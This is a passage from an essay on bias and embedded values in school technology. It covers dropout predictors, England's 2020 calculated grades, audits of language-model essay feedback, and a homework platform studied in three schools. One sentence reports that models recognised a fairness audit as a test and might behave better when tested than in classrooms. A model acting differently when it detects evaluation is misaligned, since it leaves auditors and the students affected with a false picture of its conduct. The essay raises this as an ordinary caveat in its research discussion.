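The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, then raised a legal problem. Under American law, a public body may treat people differently by race only in a narrowly tailored way and for a compelling purpose. Preventing dropout is a compelling purpose, but this is a weak defence if the system doesn't prevent it. García Mathewson reports in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using data on whole schools instead, wherever that would be enough.

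In a letter to districts, Wisconsin DPI (2023) paused DEWS and a sister system for college readiness from 12 October 2023, saying that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. It told districts to use their local data to prevent dropouts. The department has not brought either system back, and its website still has a notice that it is evaluating their future.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate has kept rising, reaching 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the state began measuring it this way in 2009–10, according to Wisconsin DPI's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This is little evidence about DEWS either way, because those students were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when schools could still see their scores.

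### Predicting who will finish college

Colleges use similar models to decide whom to admit, advise or support. In one survey of nearly 1,000 American institutions, 89% had invested in some kind of predictive analytics. Gándara and colleagues tested how such models treat different racial groups, using data from a national study that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. Among those who went to a four-year college, they looked at who had a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to leave high school.

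They trained four common types of model on 80% of the students, using 27 facts about each, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with 30 random splits. On average, the models predicted correctly for 77% of students. The predictions below come from one of the four, a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got a degree | 73% | 72% | 56% | 63% |
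| Model predicted a degree | 89% | 84% | 60% | 61% |
| Got a degree, but model predicted failure | 6% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Got no degree, but model predicted success | 73% | 65% | 33% | 28% |

Black and Hispanic students who succeeded were much more likely to have been predicted to fail than white students who succeeded. White and Asian students who failed had usually been predicted to succeed.

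The model also exaggerated the gap between White and Black students. White students were 16 percentage points more likely than Black students to get a degree, but the model was 24 points more likely to predict one for them. Yes-or-no predictions tend to widen gaps because they round each student's chance up to a yes or down to a no. If every student in one group had a 70% chance of a degree and every student in another had a 45% chance, a model that predicted the more likely outcome would predict a degree for everyone in the first group and no one in the second. A school that sees only the yes or no, and not the chance, sees the exaggerated gap.

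Gándara and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the bias. Giving extra weight in training to successful students from minority groups changed very little. Altering the other facts about students to hide their race from the model helped somewhat, especially for Black students. Building a fairness condition into the training worked best, reducing the gaps considerably without removing them. The remaining method improved the error rates but not the gap in predicted success, and its results varied more from one split of the data to the next.

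No correction could have removed every gap, because an informative model can't satisfy all four of the study's fairness measures when groups succeed at different rates. One measure is met when the model predicts success for the same share of every group, and the other three compare error rates.

The harm from the remaining errors depends on how a college uses the model. In admissions, a wrong prediction of failure may lead it to reject a student who would have succeeded. If the college uses the model to offer advice, the same mistake may bring a Black student help she didn't need. Gándara and colleagues note this second possibility, but warn that staff could also come to see minority students as likely to fail.

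### England's calculated grades

Unlike most scores used in schools, those England issued in August 2020 could not be ignored, because they were A-level grades, on which most university offers depend. The government had cancelled the summer exams on 18 March because of the pandemic. The education secretary then directed Ofqual, the exam regulator, to oversee calculated grades that would follow a similar pattern to those of earlier years.

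Ofqual explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that it wanted universities and employers to be able to trust a 2020 grade as much as any other. It could not simply use teachers' predictions, because teachers tend to be optimistic. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. If the teachers' grades had stood, the share of A-levels at A*, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, which would have affected their students' results.

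Teachers are better at putting their students in order than at predicting their grades, so Ofqual asked for both. The exam boards then worked through each subject in each school:

1. They took the school's grades in that subject over the previous three years.
2. They compared the earlier exam results of this year's students with those of the past students, and raised or lowered the expected grades to match.
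3. They handed out the resulting grades in the teachers' order, starting with the best student.

A final adjustment to the grade boundaries kept the national totals in line. Here is a simplified version with invented figures for a class of 20 at Dock School, the one with many poor students:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock's grades, 2017 to 2019 | 5% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
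| Typical grades for students with their GCSEs | 10% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 10% |
| Typical grades for students with this year's GCSEs | 15% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Calculated grades for 2020 | 10% | 25% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Number of students | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Teachers' grades | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The calculated row is the first row plus the difference between the third and the second. This year's class has better GCSE results than earlier classes, so the share of As rises from 5% to 10%. But Dock's past students did worse than their GCSEs suggested, and the calculation assumes that this year's students will too.

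Nine of the 20 students end up one grade below what their teachers gave them. The best student can't get an A*, because nobody at Dock got one in those three years and the adjustment adds none. Her own GCSEs, however good, count only towards the class's total.

### The small-class exemption

The method is unreliable for small classes, because the past results of four or five students are a poor guide to the next four or five. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past and present entries together, the boards gave more weight to the teachers' grades. With five or fewer, they used the teachers' grades alone. Ofqual said these grades were the most reliable evidence available for such classes, and acknowledged that using them had made results in some subjects much higher.

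Suppose Hill School, the better-off one, teaches further maths to five students. Their teachers are as optimistic as Dock's, and all five keep their grades. The exemption was a sensible answer to a statistical problem, and the formula did not include fees or income. But class size acted as a proxy for wealth, because small sixth-form classes are more common in fee-charging schools and rare in big colleges, which teach many poorer students.

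The results came out on 13 August. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Independent schools already had more than twice the comprehensives' share of top grades, so the rises at these two types of school were proportionally about the same. The exemption probably explains part of the pattern, though the schools' mix of students may also have changed.

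### The regulator's search for bias

Before choosing the method, Ofqual tested it by predicting the 2019 results, which it already knew. It checked whether the predictions were worse for schools with more poor students, more girls, more pupils with special educational needs or more pupils from particular ethnic groups. The effects were small. The largest was in GCSE history, where having 10 percentage points more poor white students was associated with a prediction 1.6 points too high. Ofqual concluded that the method would not worsen existing inequalities.

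Ofqual's test on the class of 2019 could not account for mistakes in teachers' rankings, because teachers had not ranked those students for Ofqual. It also counted a grade as accurate if it was within one grade of the student's actual result. By that standard, the model was accurate for more than 90% of students in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, but a university place often depends on a single grade. Averages for whole schools would also hide the fact that a brilliant student at a weak school got too low a grade if the model was too generous to one of her classmates.

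Figures that Ofqual released on results day looked worse. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the share of students from poorer backgrounds with a C or above fell from 85.0% in the teachers' grades to 74.6% after the calculation, a drop of 10.4 points, compared with 8.3 points for students from better-off backgrounds. Ofqual said that teachers had been more generous to some students and that the final grades showed no systematic bias. That is plausible. Another possible reason is that poorer students are more likely to be close to the C boundary, so the same cut would push more of them below it.

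Ofqual compared the calculated grades with results from earlier years to check whether the calculation treated groups of students worse than exams usually do. This is a fair test of a replacement for exams. But the exams already reflected a large gap between poorer students and the rest, so a calculation that reproduced it perfectly would pass. A critic who thinks that gap is unjust could therefore accept all of Ofqual's figures and still dispute its finding of "no evidence" of bias.

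The case supports the origin claim well. The government had written that grades should follow the pattern of earlier years, and anyone who read this could have predicted a method based on past results. The transfer claim hardly needed testing, since the software's output was the grade. Support for the inequality claim comes more from particular students, such as the best one at Dock, and from the small-class exemption than from the group averages.

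### Four days later

On 17 August, after protests by students, the government and Ofqual dropped the calculation. FE News' *Grading gaps in summer 2020 showed no signs of bias* (2021) attributes the decision to a lack of public confidence. Students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The same rule applied to GCSE results, which were due three days later.

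The change from calculated grades to teachers' grades raised at least one grade for more than two-thirds of A-level candidates, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021). For 10% of candidates, the calculated grades were at least three grades lower in total, across all their subjects, than the final teachers' grades. The researchers examined who these candidates were and found that students from poorer families had not been at a disadvantage. Some of the 10% surely had teachers who were too hopeful, so the model cannot have graded all of them too low, but without the exams nobody can say which candidates it did.

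The teachers' grades were no more equal than the calculated ones. Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021), in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, found no substantial new bias in them, and earlier exam results were still by far the best predictor of a student's grades. According to Schools Week's *Exams 2020* (2020), Ofqual found that the calculated GCSE grades would have matched the usual links between background and results slightly more closely than the final grades did. It also found about 6,300 GCSE entries, from students with low earlier results and no recorded family background, whose grades may have been too high. Most of these students were at independent schools, and the effect was as noticeable in the teachers' grades as in the calculated ones.

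## Language models that mark and explain

Unlike Ofqual's formula, which did one job, a language model will attempt almost anything a user asks for in words. Schools often use one through a product sold by a company that didn't build the model. Suppose Ms Reed pastes a student's essay into a marking tool of this kind. The software adds instructions that she never sees, perhaps telling the model to act as a friendly English teacher and make three comments, and sends everything to a model owned by a company such as OpenAI or Meta. The reply appears on her screen as feedback. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) reports that American school districts are piloting several tools that offer personalised feedback on writing, including Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo.

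### Where values can enter

A language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Melissa Warr, an education researcher at New Mexico State University, illustrated this in slides for the New Mexico Legislature with two unfinished sentences, "Mary had a" and "Josh had a". Most English speakers would complete the first with "little lamb". In the same way, if the text a model learned from often pairs poor students with simple lessons, the words "low-income student" make the model more likely to produce a simple lesson, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

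Companies then train the model further on people's comparisons of its answers. This makes answers like the preferred ones more common, so the model also picks up the raters' ideas of tact and good teaching. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring provider UPchieve, reports a test of two leading models from 2024. These models wrote slightly more positively about African Americans than about European Americans, whereas an older, smaller model had done the reverse. UPchieve attributed the difference to the companies' safety work, which is plausible, but the older and newer models also differed in many other ways.

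The tool maker's instructions also matter. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 participants to write career plans for pairs of people who differed only in gender. Participants worked alone, with an AI assistant given neutral instructions, or with one given sexist instructions. Those with the sexist assistant suggested more stereotyped jobs and used less assertive language about the women. The neutral assistant did not have this effect. A real company is unlikely to write such instructions on purpose, but the experiment supports the transfer claim because hidden instructions changed what people wrote.

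The model also responds to any information about the student in the prompt. A teacher may type this in, or the tool may fetch it from the school's database.

### One essay, thirteen versions

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of student descriptions with an audit, changing one input and comparing the outputs. They took 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a hill on Mars that looks like a face. They told four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on each essay. Then they sent every essay 12 more times, each time adding one sentence that described the student as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, male, female, motivated, unmotivated, above or below the class's academic standards, an English learner, or having a learning disability.

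They counted words to avoid deciding in advance what to look for. For each word, they compared its odds of appearing under one label with its odds under a contrasting label, such as Black and White, and adjusted for rare words, whose counts are less reliable. They kept the words whose difference was unlikely to be due to chance, narrowed these to the 20 most distinctive that more than one model shared, and read them in context.

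Overall, the models gave more praise and less constructive criticism to students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. Feedback for students labelled Black used "great", "powerful" and "experience" more often, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often, than feedback for students labelled White. Feedback for students labelled Hispanic used "English", "vocabulary" and "family" more often, and feedback for students labelled female used "love" more often. Students labelled as low achievers got short corrections, while those labelled as high achievers were more likely to get suggestions for strengthening an argument.

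The researchers then calculated what share of the feedback came from each label's list of 20 words, leaving out very common words. The figures below combine their average for unlabelled feedback with their estimated changes.

| Label (and its contrast) | No label | With the label | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (White) | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Hispanic (White) | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
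| Female (male) | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Below standard (above standard) | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% |
| Unmotivated (motivated) | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| English learner | 4.9% | 8.7% | none |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% | none |

The researchers chose each row's words because they were common under that label, so some rise in every row was almost certain. Comparing rows is safer, and the rise for the gender label was far smaller than for most of the others.

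The wording of the request may also have contributed. The request was for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", followed by a detail such as the student's race. A human teacher might take that as a hint that race should matter, too.

No student saw this feedback, so the audit can't show whether it would have helped or harmed them. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, worried that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better, according to The Hechinger Report. Although an English learner may well want help with grammar, the essay had the same errors with or without the label, and the extra corrections came at the expense of comments on ideas and evidence.

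Tan and colleagues also tried names alone, such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller and less consistent.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) includes an example in which ChatGPT gave a third-grader's story 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the writer as White and 0 when it described the writer as Black. This single pair of answers is much weaker evidence than the evidence above. Chatbots often answer the same prompt differently from one try to the next, so the same gap could have appeared if both prompts had described the writer as White.

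### Stated income

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026), an audit of explanations written by language models, found an effect of income almost everywhere and an effect of race in only a few places. The researchers invented 100 Indian and 100 American students. Each description included income, gender, disability, college and home area, plus race for the Americans, and caste and language of schooling for the Indians. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) explained the same maths and science problems to these students. The researchers estimated the school grade of each explanation with readability formulas, which rely mainly on word and sentence length.

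All four models gave more complex explanations to students described as rich than to those described as poor, in both countries. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.1 for rich Indian students and 10.7 for poor ones, and at 11.2 and 10.6 for rich and poor Americans. Income effects across the study ranged from small to large (0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations). Attending an elite college did not eliminate the gap between rich and poor students. Explanations for the most and least privileged combinations of traits differed by as much as 2.55 grade levels.

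In India, the most complex tenth of explanations on the maths problems all went to students taught in English. Disabled students mostly got simpler explanations, though GPT-OSS 20B gave disabled Indian students more complex ones.

Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most comparisons after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. One exception was GPT-4o, which gave simpler maths explanations to students described as partly Hispanic than to White students. Finding no effect of race doesn't guarantee equal treatment in a real school. In the United States, Black students are more likely to be poor, so a tool that gives poorer students simpler explanations will give them to a larger share of Black students.

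Simpler explanations are not always worse, and Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level teaches best. They print two explanations of a circuit problem that show what readability formulas don't measure. A rich student from one of India's top engineering institutes got one at grade 18.7, and a poor, disabled, rural student got one at grade 8.4. Both explanations subtract the lamp's voltage from the supply's to find the capacitor's, which doesn't work with alternating current because the voltages peak at different times. The complex explanation still reached the right answer, but the simple one used up its length limit on definitions and stopped before the answer, which harmed the second student more than short sentences would.

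### School type, musical taste and style

Warr had found a similar split between class and race in early versions of ChatGPT. She, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave it identical student writing with different descriptions of the writer. *BAIS* (2023), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, reports that scores did not differ significantly between students labelled Black and White, but did differ between low-income or public-school students and affluent students at elite private schools. A later post, *Racist or just biased?* (2024), adds that ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher scores to a student described as Black, but lower ones to a student who "attended an inner-city school". Americans often use "inner-city" to hint at race, so the model may have penalised the hint but not the explicit label.

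The group then tested an even subtler cue, musical taste. A student who liked classical music scored higher than one who liked rap and got more complex feedback. *genai is racist period* (2024) presented the results as evidence of racism, but six days later the researchers conceded on their blog that this reading might partly reflect their own confirmation bias. Fans of rap and classical music differ in age and income as well as race, so the test gives clearer evidence that an irrelevant detail can change a mark than of why it does.

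Similar cues can affect maths marking. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper, eight models each marked two versions of a student's work 30 times. The sums were identical, with four of six answers right, but the family shopped at an expensive grocer in one version and a discount store in the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the student who seemed richer 10 more points out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo gave two more. Five models showed no gap, but only because they gave both versions full marks despite the two wrong answers.

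Even a marking tool that isn't given a student's income still has to read the student's writing. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers in maths, programming and essay subjects. They then rewrote each one three times, with grammar errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to mark the content and ignore the style. In maths and programming the models mostly did so, even when an answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". In essays, slang lowered marks by 1.9 points out of 10 with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9.

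There were only 20 essays, and rewriting an argument in slang may make it less precise. Teachers also usually reward style in essays. Still, a school can't assume that software told to ignore style will do so.

Physics provides a cleaner test because experts can score a student's understanding and language separately. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) compares expert scores with those of eleven automatic scorers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, on 116 answers from ninth-graders in Hamburg. The students had to explain why one astronaut can hear another only when their helmets touch. With all eleven scorers, students with weaker language were more likely to get too low a mark for physics. Each point lost on a four-point language scale multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 3.9, though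 the link was not statistically significant for every scorer. Strong language did not consistently earn too high a mark. The size of the link is uncertain because the study used only one question and 116 answers.

Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers to ten questions. The models agreed less with human markers on reading questions, which depend on interpreting what a child means, than on science questions. How closely human markers agreed with each other on a question did not predict how well the models would do, so a school can't assume that a question its teachers find easy to mark is safe to give to a model.

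### Newer models

Most of these models are much less capable than those on sale in late 2026, so the results may be out of date. Few of the more recent tests involve marking.

Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as school counsellors and answer multiple-choice questions about 900 short descriptions of students. When a description contained only a label, advice on life after school was 0.59 points less ambitious for a low-income student and 0.39 points more ambitious for an affluent student than for an unlabelled one, on a four-point scale. Income mattered more than race, as Gupta and colleagues also found.

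However, only about 15% of the comparisons between groups were significant. The average bias was 0.19 points when the descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included marks and attendance. This suggests that the models rely on stereotypes mainly when they have little other information. This pattern may not hold for feedback on writing, since in the essay audit the labels changed the comments even though the model had the whole essay.

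*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as tutors for a simulated student in maths, physics and chemistry. The researchers varied one label describing the student at a time and scored how well each model taught, for example whether it spotted mistakes and gave useful next steps. Labels for first language and immigration made more difference than labels for gender or income. The stronger models were not fairer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the smallest gaps when given direct labels, but one of the largest when given only a name. Extra training in how to teach reduced one model's bias in tone when correcting physics and chemistry students, but increased its bias in how well it spotted mistakes in maths and physics.

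Their summary figures run from 0 (no gap) to 1 and ignore which group did better, so random variation pushes them above zero. With the 150 physics questions that GPT-5 mini answered, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.07. Its gap of 0.21 for students whose first language was not English is well above that, but the many results around 0.10 mean little.

An audit outside education tested the newest models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction. An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

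When Vohra and Ravikiran put identical applications side by side and later asked the models what the request was for, the models nearly always called it a test of fairness. A model might behave better in an obvious test than in a classroom. This is less of a concern for the essay audit, because each request contained one essay and one description.

### What a tool knows about a student

Teachers are unlikely to type "the student is Black" into a marking tool. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) describes how Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, uses her own AI writing coach. She gives it her rubric and a goal, such as getting a student from three sentences to five, and avoids describing the student's background.

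Other labels are much more likely to reach the model. A teacher could reasonably consider a learning disability or a need for help with English relevant, and in the essay audit both labels changed the feedback a good deal. Learning platforms often store this information, along with past marks. In England, school databases also record who qualifies for free school meals, so a tool connected to one could give the model a fairly direct sign of low income.

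Products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI use the models in the essay audit, according to Sparks. But Phalen told Sparks that researchers don't know what student information these tools receive once schools connect them to other systems. Most platforms also keep the instructions they give the model private. The audits show how a model responds to a label, but they don't measure how often real tools supply one.

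### Compared with a teacher

Teachers have similar biases. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, praised minority students' work too much and held back criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Feser and Tschisgale cite studies in which a student's language affected the marks physics teachers gave for understanding. Adamczyk and colleagues found that their models repeated some known human biases, such as low expectations of poor students, but reversed others. With minimal information, the models gave more ambitious college advice to Black girls than to students with no demographic label, whereas teachers tend to underestimate Black students.

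Teachers also vary their feedback with the quality of the work. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), university instructors wrote an average of 59 words per comment, while the models wrote 23 to 28. The instructors' comments became warmer as grades rose, but the models' tone hardly changed. The teacher in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) praised high performers 209 times and low performers 91 times. A weak student may therefore find a model kinder but learn less from its tone about how well they are doing.

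A fair test would give teachers the same essays with the same labels. Tan and colleagues did not do this, so their results can't show whether a student labelled Black would get more useful criticism from a person. Whether the tool helps may also depend on what it replaces. If Ms Reed spends ten minutes on each of 30 essays, marking them takes five hours, and she may manage it twice a term. A slightly biased comment could still help a student if nobody would otherwise have read the draft, but it would leave the student worse off if it replaced one of Ms Reed's comments.

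Even if a language model were as biased as teachers are on average, its bias would affect students differently. A student has many teachers over the years, and their biases may partly cancel out. If every school buys a tool built on the same model, the same bias affects the student in every class until somebody changes the model.

### Whose values these are

The income effect appeared in models from rival companies in the United States and China, which makes it unlikely to be one company's policy. All the models learned from large amounts of human writing, so the wider culture is the most likely source. Gupta and colleagues are more cautious, and say they can't separate the effects of shared training text from those of similar later training or common design choices.

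The company that trains the model still has some influence. GPT-OSS 20B reversed the usual disability effect for Indian students, and Llama punished slang more heavily than Qwen did. Adamczyk and colleagues take such differences as a sign that bias may depend on training choices rather than being inevitable. The maker of the classroom tool decides which facts about the student to send to the model and what to ask for. If it asks for personalised feedback but supplies only a label, the model has to fill in the rest from whatever the culture associates with that label.

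These findings fit the origin claim poorly on the intention account, because tool makers aim at personalisation and nothing in the audits suggests that anyone wanted poor students to get simpler physics. The lowered expectations would still count against the tool on the affordance account.

An emphasis on correction may come closer to being the builders' own value. Even without any label, more than a tenth of the words in the essay audit's feedback came from the list that marked low achievers, such as "should", "spelling" and "error". Tan told The Hechinger Report that this standard feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. Perhaps nobody chose this approach to teaching writing, but a tool maker who keeps it after reading the audit will have done so.

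## How schools use the same software differently

An audit of a marking tool shows what appears on the teacher's screen, but finding out what the teacher does next requires spending time in the school. In *Uncovering Edtech's Embedded Values*, Couceiro, Eynon and Hakimi (2026) studied the interface of a maths homework platform they call Strobe Maths, and then its use in three English secondary schools. The platform's and schools' names are pseudonyms.

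Couceiro and colleagues call their method a socio-technical audit, though it works quite differently from audits of language models. One researcher did all the fieldwork. She worked through the software as a school manager, a teacher and a student, following three common routes in each role and noting what was most prominent on the pages. She also spent 10 to 14 weeks in each school between autumn 2023 and spring 2025. The article draws on 173 classroom observations, seven student workshops and 127 interviews, with 42 teachers, 67 students and 18 parents or carers.

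### What the screen puts first

Strobe Maths sets different homework for each student. It builds a profile of a student's speed and accuracy from their answers to the first 100 questions, then chooses later questions and spaces them out to help the student remember. Each question comes with a help video. The company says its mission is to develop confidence through personalised learning.

Teachers log in to a nearly empty page with a large homework table in the middle. For each class, a coloured bar shows how many students have finished (green), started (yellow) or not started (grey). A button opens a list of the students in one class, showing what percentage of questions each has got right, how long they spent and which day they finished. A purple flag marks a student who has watched the video, tried a question six times and still got it wrong. The students who have done the least are at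 the top, as in the invented list that Ms Reed and Mr Shaw used in opposite ways.

Students see each week's homework marked green, orange or red. A week turns green only when they have answered every compulsory question correctly, and they can keep trying until they do. They can't reopen a task once they have finished it.

Couceiro and colleagues interpret these pages as reflecting three values: completion (getting 100% of the questions right), time on task and punctuality. Teachers can also look up a student's answers to single questions, which would give them a better idea of what the student understands. But teachers in all three schools said they didn't have time for this, and mostly used the information the page showed first.

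The reading of the interface is convincing, but it doesn't show that the values came from the company. Couceiro and colleagues call them corporate values based on the software and the company's public website, without design documents or staff interviews. The company may have put minutes and dates on the front page because it believes in hard work, because schools asked for them, or because a computer can count them easily. On the philosophers' intention account, what the product embodies would depend on which reason was the real one.

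Two of the three values are also older than the software. A paper mark book records who handed in homework and whether it was late. But a teacher can't tell from an exercise book whether a page of sums took ten minutes or an hour, so time on task is the most likely of the three to have come into schools with the platform.

### Three schools

| | Draymoor Academy | Milborough High | Hawthorne Park |
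|---|---|---|---|
| Students | About 1,300 | About 1,500 | About 1,200, all girls |
| Region | North West | North West | South East |
| Share on free school meals | Well above average | Above average | Above average |
| GCSE results in maths and English | Below average | Above average | Well above average |
| Freedom to choose how to use technology | Little | Some | Most |

At Draymoor, which belonged to a chain of schools that made most technology decisions centrally, students got detention for unfinished homework. Teachers often put the homework list on the classroom whiteboard. In one lesson the teacher read out the names of students who would get a detention, then told another student that 25 minutes was not enough and that the minimum was 40. The platform counted the minutes, but the school seems to have set the minimum.

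Mercy, aged 12, thought this was unfair. She said she got a detention for spending 12 minutes and scoring 90%, while a student who spent 40 minutes and scored 20% did not. Katerina, a parent, said her daughter had stopped at 78% after 40 minutes because she didn't understand the rest. The school told Katerina that her daughter had to spend an hour online even when she was stuck, which Katerina took to mean staring at the screen.

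Milborough High turned the same figures into a competition. The head of maths was proud that the school was in the 80th percentile worldwide for completing Strobe Maths homework. One teacher told a class of 11- and 12-year-olds that they were the best in their year. In an earlier lesson, the same class was told to bring in any questions they were stuck on, "because we want to keep that 100% going". This was good advice, but it was given to protect the class's record. Each week teachers also picked three students from the top of the list and called them to their desk to talk about their homework.

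Hawthorne Park had the best results, the most equipment and the mildest approach. Students who had fallen behind went to a lunchtime "homework club", where they could eat and talk while they worked. The teacher would still glance at the screen as each girl came in, tell her which weeks needed attention and might add that she should "get more in the greens". The researcher noted that the teachers actively helped students but still talked more about completion and time spent than about learning.

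### What the schools had in common

Students at all three schools found ways to turn the page green without doing the maths. They guessed until an answer was right, paid classmates £1 to £5, or photographed the question with an app such as Photomath or Gauth. Veronica, a 13-year-old at Milborough, said an app cut her homework from an hour and a half to 30 minutes, and that without it she sat there crying.

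Cheating of this kind also spoils the personalisation. The platform sets harder questions after right answers, even when they came from an app or an older brother. Eleri, aged 15, knew that using an app for answers would put her at the wrong level, but she did it anyway when she was really struggling. The students who most need easier questions are probably the ones most tempted to cheat.

The figures also affected how some students judged one another. Idris, aged 12, inferred from the display that students who took a long time had put in effort and those who finished quickly were "just generally smart". Others liked having the record. Malika, who didn't always finish her homework, said she wanted to know where she was going wrong.

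Teachers mostly believed that the platform worked. One teacher at Hawthorne Park had made a graph showing that students who completed more assignments got better grades in practice exams. Conscientious students would do more homework and get better grades with any product or none, so the graph can't show whether the platform helped.

These findings seem to partly support the transfer claim. Each school followed its own habits to some extent, since a student who missed an assignment had a very different week at Draymoor than at Hawthorne Park. But in all three schools, teachers and students used the front page's terms to talk about maths homework. The software seems to have strongly influenced what teachers noticed, while each school decided what happened to students who missed work.

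Nobody observed the schools before they had Strobe Maths, so it is hard to tell how much the platform shaped them. Draymoor already believed in repetition, consistency and close control, and staff saw the platform as a cheap way to get more of them. Milborough already had a competitive streak. Each school may have liked the platform because it suited the school's existing values, a relation Winner called "strongly compatible". Couceiro and colleagues say the values of the platform and the school reinforced each other. They may be right, but separating the two influences would take a different kind of study, such as one of a school that changed platform but kept its staff and rules.

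### Who got the attention, and who got the help

All three schools had more students on free school meals than average, so the comparison includes no well-off school and can't show that Strobe Maths widens the gap between rich and poor schools. The evidence for the inequality claim comes from within the schools.

Because the list starts with whoever has done least, the same students tend to get the teacher's attention every week. At Milborough, 220 students, about one in seven, hadn't started their homework one week. The head of maths said many of them were weaker students who felt overwhelmed by the prospect of an hour's maths. The platform also requires students to write their working on paper beside a code, and asks for a code at random to check. Amina, aged 11, said teachers always checked the worst students' booklets and never checked the best students' booklets. Extra attention could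 be what a struggling student needs, but checking that she has done the work is different from helping her with it.

The rest of the evidence concerns help, and the worst case was Draymoor's internal exclusion room. Schools use such rooms as an alternative to suspension. Students who had broken the behaviour rules spent from one lesson to a few days there, and many of them had special educational needs or spoke English as an additional language. The school assigned about 70 students a day to the room, which had space for 27. The school had recently given each of these students a device so they wouldn't fall behind, and staff encouraged them to use Strobe Maths and other platforms.

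Whenever the researcher observed, fewer than 20% of the students were using the platforms. Many of those on Strobe Maths seemed to need help, and there weren't enough staff to give it. The member of staff in charge said behaviour had improved a lot since the devices arrived, but did not mention learning. Jessica, aged 14, who spent a lot of time there, said, "I feel like I always need someone next to me".

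Milborough used the same product in a support room for students with special educational needs, where a teaching assistant was often free. One boy there sometimes googled the answers, but when the assistant sat with him, he talked through the steps and checked what he knew. He is only one student, but the contrast between the rooms fits what Jessica said.

It is hard to blame the software for Draymoor's room. The room would have been short of staff anyway, and a pile of worksheets would have helped Jessica no more than a laptop. A device may make such a room easier to justify, because the students appear to have work at their own level and the adults can tell themselves that nobody is falling behind. That is a guess about the adults that the observations don't test.

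Couceiro and colleagues conclude that the platform's values deepen existing inequities. They have good evidence that struggling students got more monitoring, and that at Draymoor the students who most needed an adult often didn't have one. They did not measure learning. The students they interviewed volunteered, and the parents replied to emails, so the study probably missed families with poor internet access, as the authors acknowledge.

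### Minecraft in three American schools

Strobe Maths does one job, and its front page steers teachers towards a particular view of that job. More open-ended tools leave more up to the school. Rafalow (2020), in *Digital Divisions*, compared three well-equipped middle schools in California, also under pseudonyms, where students had similar digital skills before any teacher got involved. Nearly all of them played online with friends on phones, laptops and games consoles, and had learned to edit videos, build things and communicate through this play. In *How Digital Divisions at School Impose Barriers to Connected Learning* (Connected Learning Alliance, 2020), a post about the book, Rafalow reports over 600 hours of fieldwork, split evenly between the schools.

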